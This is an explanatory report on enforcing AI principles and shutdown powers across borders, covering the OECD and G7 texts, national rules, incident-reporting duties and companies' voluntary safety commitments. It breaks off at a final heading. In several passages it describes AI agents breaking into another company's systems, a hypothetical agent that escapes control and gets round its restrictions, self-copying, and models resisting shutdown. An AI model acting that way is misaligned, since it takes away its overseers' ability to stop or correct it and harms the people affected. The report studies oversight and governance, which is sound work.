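# Enforcing Shared AI Principles Across Borders, Including the Power to Shut Systems Down

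## What have governments agreed about AI, and what makes a rule enforceable?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human supervision. It can write and run code, open files, browse the web and use other companies' services. A company in one country might build an agent that a bank in a second country uses, running on servers in a third. Governments broadly agree that people should be able to stop such an agent if it starts doing damage, but they have agreed on much less about who may give the order, or what happens if the company, the bank or the owner of the servers refuses.

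The company that develops the model and makes it available is the provider. The bank, which uses the system in its own work, is the deployer. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference, and in this case it happens in the third country. Many providers keep their weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, making it an open-weight model, and cannot recall the copies.

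### What the shared principles ask for

The first agreement between governments on AI was the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), known as the OECD AI Principles. The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, up from 36 when its Council adopted the text in May 2019. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania signed up alongside the members, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD now counts 47 adherents to the principles. In June 2019, G20 leaders endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, which matters because the G20 includes China and the OECD does not.

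The other main text is narrower. In October 2023 the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the EU) issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which builds on the OECD principles and sets out eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. A wider Friends Group, which supports the spirit of the Hiroshima process, had 66 members in March 2026, alongside 38 partner organisations, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

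| | OECD AI Principles | G7 Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, including under foreseeable misuse | Test at several points before and after release, with outside testers as well as staff; secure the model weights |
| Transparency | Tell people when they are dealing with AI; where feasible, explain outputs; let those harmed challenge them | Publish a report on each significant new release, with test results and known limits |
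| Accountability | Keep data, processes and decisions traceable; manage risk at every phase | Adopt and disclose risk policies; share information on incidents with other developers and public authorities |
| Human control | Build in a capacity for human oversight; have mechanisms to override, repair or decommission a harmful system | No provision on override or shutdown |

Only the bottom row bears on the agent in three countries. Clause 1.4(b) of the OECD text, on overriding and decommissioning, dates from a revision in May 2024, half a year after the G7 finished its code. The G7 code lists the possibility that a model might copy itself or train other models among the risks developers should test for. After release, developers should watch for incidents and take "appropriate action", which could include switching a system off but doesn't have to.

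Political support for human control has grown since then. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to rally behind it as a core principle, in remarks his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester. On 4 December King Charles III hosted the launch of ten principles that came out of confidential talks between AI companies, officials and academics. One is that humans must always be in control, because the "stakes are ultimate".

 

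ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) lists people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. The Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the talks, says in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

### Soft law and binding rules

Neither the OECD principles nor the G7 code is binding. The OECD Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, but it adopted the AI principles as a Recommendation, which expresses a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best to follow it. The G7 cannot pass laws, as the law firm White & Case's *AI Watch* points out, and its code is voluntary guidance until governments work out something more lasting.

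Soft law means principles, codes and declarations that states or companies endorse without being legally bound to follow them. A binding rule imposes a legal duty, and a court or public authority can act if someone breaches it. Only one of the international instruments in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of the field, is binding. It is a Council of Europe treaty, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

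Governments have reasons to start with soft law: it is quicker to write than binding law, and there is far more of it, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) records. In *Global Trends in AI Governance*, a World Bank report, Appaya and Ng (2024) describe soft law as adaptable but weak, because its high-level principles stop short of binding rights and responsibilities. They describe binding law as clear and enforceable, but expensive to run and liable to go out of date.

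Governments also rely mainly on soft law at home, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which covers 101 instruments. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have binding law on general-purpose AI, but the EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions, and India has one. Only six of the 101 instruments are the detailed regulations that normally put a statute into practice. The survey also found mandatory wording in texts with no binding force, so the word "must" or "shall" does not show that a rule is enforceable.

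### What a rule needs before anyone can enforce it

There is no official test of enforceability, but six things seem necessary.

1. A named addressee. Some particular person or organisation has to owe the duty.
2. A determinate duty. An outsider who knew all the facts could tell whether the addressee had met it.
3. Obtainable evidence. Someone other than the addressee has to be able to get at those facts.
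4. An authority with power to act, such as a court or a regulator that can investigate and give orders.
5. A sanction, heavy enough that ignoring the order costs more than obeying it.
6. Reach over the addressee. The authority needs a hold on the company, its staff or its property, and a state's power to compel ordinarily ends at its borders.

Volkswagen's diesel fraud met all six conditions, even though it crossed a border. American law limited what a carmaker's vehicles could emit, and the German company programmed its cars to cheat the tests. This hid the evidence for a time, but once the fraud came out, federal prosecutors took the company to court in Michigan. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law halts dangerous machines, reports that the company received a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and two individuals received prison sentences of 40 and 84 months. The United States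 could reach the company because it sold cars there.

### The override clause put to the test

Clause 1.4(b) of the OECD principles gives a very different result when judged against the same six conditions. Under this clause, it should be possible for systems to be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely" if they risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour.

The clause begins "Mechanisms should be in place" but does not specify who should provide them. The answer has to come from the opening of the section, where the OECD calls on all AI actors to apply the principles according to their roles. An AI actor is anyone who plays an active part in a system's lifecycle. The provider and the bank both qualify, and a firm that only rents out servers may or may not. Each could reasonably assume that the off-switch was someone else's job. Perez describes how this can go wrong with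 a much simpler machine. In February 2026 a man became trapped in an escalator at a station in Massachusetts. Any rider could have pressed the marked stop button, but it was no one's particular job, and for more than twenty minutes riders walked past without pressing it.

The duty is not determinate either. It applies to "undue" harm and "undesired" behaviour without specifying who judges them, and it requires the mechanisms only "as appropriate". Repairing a system may satisfy the duty even where decommissioning it would be safer. The duty has no time limit and does not address copies of the system on other machines. A determinate version might require a provider to stop all inference on the servers it controls within an hour of an order and to rehearse this twice a year, which an inspector could check.

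The OECD asks AI actors to keep records that would let them respond to inquiries, but it gives nobody a right to inquire. The closest thing to a source of evidence is the public reports that organisations have been able to file since February 2025 on how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. When the OECD (2026) launched a second version in May, more than fifty organisations pledged to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat checks only that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question, and that its links and other supporting material open. It does not verify the substance of the reports. The code also has no provision on override,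 so a developer could follow the letter of all eleven actions without having a way to shut its system down.

No authority enforces the clause. An OECD committee must report on how the Recommendation is working within five years of its last revision and at least every ten years after that, but the Recommendation gives the committee no power to hear complaints or issue orders.

There is also no sanction. Under the G7 reporting scheme, the OECD can remove an organisation from its web page, for instance if the organisation stops reporting or acts out of line with what it reported. Removal could embarrass a company, but a listing was never a certificate of compliance, and a company that never joined can't be removed.

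As written, the principles have almost unlimited reach. The OECD addresses its principles to all AI actors, and White & Case note that the G7 texts are not confined to any territory. The principles could therefore cover the agent's provider, its deployer and the owner of the servers, wherever they are. But they don't give any of the three governments power over a company in another country.

The OECD meant to write a guide for legislators, so it would be unfair to fault it for not writing a statute. It says that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system or of the system's lifecycle in their frameworks and guidance. An order from one country is easier to follow in another if both mean the same thing by "AI system". But White & Case point out that the EU's definition differs from the OECD's, and in their judgement international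 principles do not seem to have produced consistency in practice. Even a perfect common vocabulary would help mainly with the second condition, and authority, sanction and reach would still have to come from somewhere else.

### Being able to stop a system and being allowed to

Stopping an AI system requires both shutdown capability, the technical means to halt the system, limit it or cut access to it, and shutdown authority, the legal power to order someone to do so. The OECD's clause 1.4(b) asks only for mechanisms, so it covers capability but not authority. A provider could build a working off-switch without any public body gaining the right to order its use.

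Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, studied whether legal authority or technical means is missing when AI does harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded some 1,400 incidents from a public database, using a protocol fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, someone could usually have intervened but had no clear authority. With vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means were mostly missing. The proportions are rough because they rest on language models' judgements about what might have happened. The split is still informative because the two groups need different remedies, with clearer legal powers mattering more for the first and better off-switches for the second.

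Two events in 2026 show that the authority to enforce a rule and the technical means to do so can exist separately. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own infrastructure without knowing whose agents they were, but it had no authority over the agents or their developer.

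In the three-country case, the provider can cut off the bank's access if the provider runs the service itself. The bank can revoke the agent's passwords, and the owner of the servers can turn them off. These three parties are in different countries, under different governments. If the bank uses an open-weight model instead, the provider cannot stop the copy running in the third country, even if the provider's government orders a stop and the provider is willing to obey.

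## Why have shared principles not become shared rules?

Before anyone could enforce the OECD's override clause, a legislature would have to decide who has the duty, how quickly they must act and which authority can compel them. Governments have been making such decisions separately, and the results are very different. The most detailed record of these differences is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which Josephine Schwab and colleagues published in August 2026.

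Five researchers studied the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, from Kenya to Japan. All of them matter as markets or rule-makers, but none is home to a developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so the United States and China are excluded. In June and July 2026, the researchers read the original laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They recorded every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a full search found no provision, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

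Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions cover at least three of the four subjects, so governments largely agree on what needs attention. But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The categories are based partly on EU law, which helps the EU score well. The data also covers what texts require, which can differ from what happens in practice. For example, a Japanese interviewee said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

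### Shared words, separate purposes

Broad wording lets governments agree while meaning different things. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to loss of control, in which human oversight no longer constrains an AI system. Ethics texts in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales, in Australia, limits self-replication and asks for real-time kill switches. India's guidelines call for a human to approve critical actions, and under the EU's code of practice, developers commit to a process for deciding when not to proceed. All four governments could sign a statement that humans must stay in control without changing their texts. Yet an agent that quietly copied itself to a second server would break the New South Wales limit, while the Emirati texts would apply only if it hurt or deceived someone.

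Governments also disagree about which models to regulate. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, though the provider can argue otherwise. Korea sets its threshold ten times higher and also requires that the model be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore bring its provider extra duties in the EU but fall below Korea's threshold. Most other jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI describe it in words, without a numerical threshold.

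The rules differ partly because each law is meant to protect something different. The EU regulates AI largely as product safety, by setting conditions on what companies may sell. The first aim of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is to improve the functioning of the internal market. China started from control of information. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) lists Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (media that AI has made or altered) and generative AI services. The rules on generative AI, from 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values".

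American states have mostly asked large developers for disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes them publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but a California Legislature analysis notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for what they disclose. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that nothing in Californian law sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A developer could in principle comply by describing a serious danger accurately and following its own framework.

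Existing institutions make the rules diverge further. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies that help govern AI, and about four in five existed before they took on that role. A financial supervisor can impose AI duties on banks quickly because it already has power over them, but it has none over the company that built a bank's model. Its rules may also require reports only for suspicious transactions or service outages, so a dangerous failure that causes neither could go unrecorded.

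### Rivalry and weak market pressure

States also fear that strict rules will make them fall behind rivals. Anton Leicht, whose criticism of middle-power regulation Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that international agreements cannot bind a US government that considers control over its own AI development strategically essential. Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, believe that rivalry rules out binding commitments for now and that global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. These are analysts' judgements. More direct evidence comes from a Canadian expert, who told Schwab and colleagues that Canada prefers sector-specific rules because it prioritises commercialisation. Moses reports that a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

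A strict law can sometimes spread without a treaty. After companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, they had little reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI is different, because a provider can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full documentation and everyone else the legal minimum. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that companies that sign the EU's code will probably follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive.

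A provider that built an off-switch to comply with EU rules would have it everywhere, but would be obliged to use it only where the law required it.

### Regulators who cannot compel

Nine of the 144 bodies in the survey are dedicated AI regulators, and five of the nine have no enforcement powers. Those five are safety and measurement institutes in the UK, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, which governments set up to study AI rather than regulate the companies that make it. On a wider count of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers, and one of the four has only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

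Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is the only one of these bodies that can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. If it found that a model resisted shutdown, it could not make the company change the model.

The law on testing has the same weakness. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law, and two of those six apply to the company that built the model: one in the EU's AI Act and one in Korea's Framework Act. Only four of the 136, three in New South Wales and one in India, involve testing whether people can stop or override a system.

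Schwab and colleagues also concluded that national bans largely could not supply material for international red lines, meaning agreed prohibitions on the most dangerous kinds of AI. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern how people use a system, 24 what it can do and 13 a harmful result. Only one addresses chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none addresses offensive hacking capability. No prohibition specifies how capable a system must be before the ban applies, and 56% do not indicate who would notice a breach.

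These counts somewhat understate the existing law. The researchers left out defence and national security and counted only provisions aimed at general-purpose AI, so an ordinary ban on biological weapons would not be counted. Still, a negotiator seeking a common text on AI that escapes control would find most of the existing bans in Emirati instruments, few of which are legally binding.

### Principles or specific rules

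Even a government with strong regulators and no rivals would have to decide how specific its rules should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, to specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol.

Specific rules tell developers what to do and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that knows what outcome it wants but not which conduct would achieve it, but they leave developers less certain and cost more to enforce. For example, an inspector could easily check a rule that providers must be able to stop inference within an hour, but a provider could pass every drill while a copy of the system ran on someone else's machines. A principle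 that providers must keep their systems under control would cover the copy, but the provider and the regulator might spend years arguing over what it required.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with binding principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. More specific rules should probably follow over time. They rest this on seven assumptions:

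- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

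Anyone who rejects some of these might reasonably want more rules from the start. The fourth makes close oversight essential, because a company with the wrong incentives will interpret a principle in its own favour. Outside the EU, few of the bodies that test models can correct that interpretation, which weakens the case for relying on principles there.

Regulators have since combined broad rules with detailed ones. The EU put broad duties for general-purpose models in the AI Act and the details in a voluntary code of practice. Providers can also show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. These models still have no official technical standard, so the EU's most detailed requirements apply only to companies that signed the code.

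California's SB 53 leaves most of the detail to large developers, who write their own safety frameworks. The state can seek a penalty if a company fails to follow its framework. New York's RAISE Act originally differed from SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law and let a new state office write further rules.

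California may now be moving towards rules. In September 2026, two years after vetoing a tougher law, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Under the resulting recommendations, the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards and would require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor's office, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). This is roughly the path Schuett and colleagues expected, but so far these are only recommendations.

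### One incident under four sets of rules

The duty to report serious incidents shows how much the rules differ. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a provider discovers that one of its models has escaped human control. A bank in Seoul was using the model as an agent to handle payments. The agent got round its restrictions and disabled a payments network and part of a European power grid, injuring twelve people and causing $40 million of damage. The power is back and nobody is in further danger. The provider trained the model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, offers it in all four jurisdictions, had $2 billion in revenue last year and has signed the EU's code.

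| | California | New York | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | Same as California | A serious incident; the code includes serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Nothing in the Framework Act; financial guidelines cover AI incidents that could grow into a systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery: 16 March | 72 hours from learning enough for a reasonable belief: 9 a.m. on 4 March | "Without undue delay" in the act; 2 days in the code: 3 March | "Immediately", with no fixed period |
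| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office | The financial supervisor, which hears from the bank |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The American entries come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the RAISE amendments. If the danger were ongoing, both states would also require the provider to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the two-day limit in the EU's code. A provider that had not signed the code would have no fixed number of days in which to report.

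If the provider never reported at all, it would risk penalties of up to $1 million in each state for a first violation and up to $60 million in the EU. Korea could not fine it, because the Framework Act has no channel for reporting serious incidents, and the financial guidelines are voluntary and apply to the bank. Schwab and colleagues note that a draft notice under the act, which was out for consultation in mid-2026, may close part of this gap. The two American penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller frontier developer has to report too but faces no such penalty if it doesn't.

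If the same outage had injured nobody, the provider would owe no report in California or New York unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The damage is far below the $1 billion at which both states treat property loss as catastrophic. The provider would still have to tell the AI Office within two days. The definition of a reportable incident therefore matters more than the deadline, because a narrow definition could keep an incident from ever reaching an authority, not just delay the report.

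The reports would not be interchangeable either. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The Commission has its own template, which MLex (2025) reported on in November. Both states can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Neither law extends this to foreign rules, so a report to the AI Office would not satisfy either state's requirement.

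### The case for letting rules differ

Some of this variety may be useful. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), warns that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. It presents California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and the state's experience as something other governments can learn from. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. The report does not argue against international rules, but the risk of entrenching ineffective policies is greater with a treaty, which is harder to amend than a state law. The EU legislated early and has already postponed part of its AI Act.

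India's guidelines offer an alternative to the EU's reliance on fines. They propose a national incident database that carries no threat of penalty, in the hope that companies will report more openly. Nobody yet knows which approach will bring more incidents to light, and it would be harder to find out if every country adopted fines now.

To learn from such an experiment, though, regulators have to count the same kinds of incidents. The outage that injured nobody would appear in the EU's figures but not in California's, so a lower Californian total would be weak evidence that the state's approach was working. Governments could agree on what counts as an incident and still try out different deadlines and penalties. The European Commission (2025) took a step in this direction by trying to match its draft guidance on high-risk systems to the OECD's reporting framework where possible.

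The argument for variety is also weaker when one country's mistake can hurt another. A state that tries a poor method of licensing AI tutors will mostly harm its own pupils, and its neighbours can learn from its mistake. But if a state's shutdown rules fail, an agent that keeps running may do damage in a country that has stricter rules and had no say in the weaker ones.

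## How far do AI companies' voluntary commitments bind them?

A company can make the same promise in every country where its models run, without waiting for legislation. The consequences of breaking that promise depend on whether anyone else has a legal right to enforce it, and in most cases nobody does.

### From Seoul to the White House

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which the risk from a model would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, and the commitments gave no authority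 the power to enforce them.

The US government has testing agreements with individual companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, inherited 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The parties have since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), and developers may hand over versions with their safeguards reduced or removed.

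In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, and Perez attributes the government's leverage to the voluntary agreements. An executive order from the same month expressly withheld authority for mandatory preclearance of new models. OpenAI may still have felt it had little choice, because the government had just used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

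In August the White House briefed leading companies on a wider review scheme, also voluntary, under which a developer can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration does not plan to publish the rules. Her sources said that open-weight models appear to fall outside the scheme and that officials had not clearly defined which models count as state of the art. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has followed the rules.

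The most prominent promise so far fits on one page. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of controls and audits that each company agreed to:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and guard against unintended hacking.
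2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them.

None of the layers requires a company to be able to stop a model or sets out when it should. A board committee could decide that fixing a problem requires switching the model off, or it could accept a software patch and leave the model running.

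Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. The accord meets the first of the six conditions for an enforceable rule because it names the companies that owe the duty. It also improves the evidence, since an outside auditor would examine each company's controls. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord neither empowers a public authority to act on the findings nor penalizes companies for ignoring them.

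### Withholding a model and halting one

Companies' own safety frameworks are more detailed than the accord, and Anthropic's shows how much a promise to pause can change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under this policy the company would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

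Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, therefore makes the company's promises to delay depend on competitors. One promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

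A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the use of AI to do AI research has probably helped to double the pace of progress. If Anthropic had such a model and could not show that it was safe, while a rival was three months behind, its promise to delay would not apply. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the promise does not cover, but the decision would be its own. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether to go ahead. If their case rests heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

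OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee can reverse it. The company reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on a review of the safety case before release once a model reaches a critical capability level. The February 2025 version warned that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers did the same.

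The three frameworks cover decisions to train or release a model in much more detail than decisions to halt one that customers already use. Anthropic's policy mentions pausing deployment, but its governance section sets no procedure or deadline for withdrawing a running model and doesn't require rehearsals. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision covers the risk that a misaligned model might interfere with its operators' ability to shut it down. That could lead to better off-switches, but the revision doesn't specify when the company must use them. Even if a provider kept its promise to withhold a new model, the agent already at work in the bank would continue to operate.

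A "pause" can also be much narrower than a shutdown. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted internal work on its Astra model. Such a restriction limits what a company's own staff do with a model but doesn't affect the systems its customers already have. No federal law specifies when a restriction like this must begin or what must happen before it ends.

### The call to pace development

Companies have since discussed slowing down together, which would address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories called for an international ability to control the pace of automated AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories and that companies coordinate checkpoints as their models reach new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google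 DeepMind endorsed it the same day, according to Perez, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to hosting outside evaluators.

AI companies can endorse a slower pace more easily than they can agree on one, partly because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. They have asked Washington for an exemption so that they can agree on limits. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that seek both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests, and he points to several existing routes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. The pacing proposal would govern how quickly new capabilities arrive,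 but even with an exemption it would not settle who stops a system that is already running.

### Whether companies have kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scores sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

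A zero here means that a company had published nothing to show that it kept the promise, so a company with excellent security could still have scored zero. But a promise that outsiders cannot check does little to reassure them. The security of model weights matters a great deal for shutdown, because a developer cannot switch off a stolen copy.

Anthropic also reviewed the first year of its own policy in October 2024 and reported a few lapses, which its website still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed work. Anthropic therefore assessed the harm from its own lapses and changed the deadline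 it had missed, though its reason for the change may well be sound.

Outside checks on AI companies have increased since then. Anthropic's current policy calls for a third-party review roughly once a year, though only of whether the company followed its main procedures, and the White House accord adds independent auditors at six companies. California's SB 53 also now requires disclosures from large developers. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to what companies disclose today, and they never measured whether a company would give up revenue to keep a promise.

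### What promises do well and where they fail

Companies can make voluntary commitments quickly. The White House accord came seventeen days after Amodei's essay, while Congress remains at an impasse over AI legislation. Voluntary commitments also draw on the knowledge of the people who build the models, and companies can revise them as that knowledge grows. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but warns that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

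The most important advantage of voluntary commitments here is that they can work across borders. A provider that promises to suspend dangerous agents can do so for a customer in any country, without a foreign court having to recognise an order, as long as it runs the model itself. For the bank's agent, a promise that the provider kept would work better than a stop order that it could ignore.

The company also judges when its promise applies, which is a problem because it may overrule its own experts when they see a danger. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A company's expertise is a good reason to let it help write the thresholds, but a weaker reason to let it decide alone whether it has crossed them.

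Companies can also rewrite their commitments. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes made it stricter. Version 3.2, for example, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The February rewrite was the contentious one. The person who led it pointed out in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The same person accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

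Critics think this understates the change. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that revising a policy as one learns is very different from making it conditional on what competitors do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently. Both sides agree that the company had the power to make the change. Outsiders could object because the old and new texts were published side by side, but they had no way to hold Anthropic to the old text.

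A promise also can't bind a company that never made it. All six signatories of the White House accord are American, and Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Nolan notes that the August review scheme seems to leave out the open-weight models that worry Washington most, which come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. If the bank's agent ran on one of those models, neither the accord nor the review scheme would help to stop it.

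### Turning a promise into a legal duty

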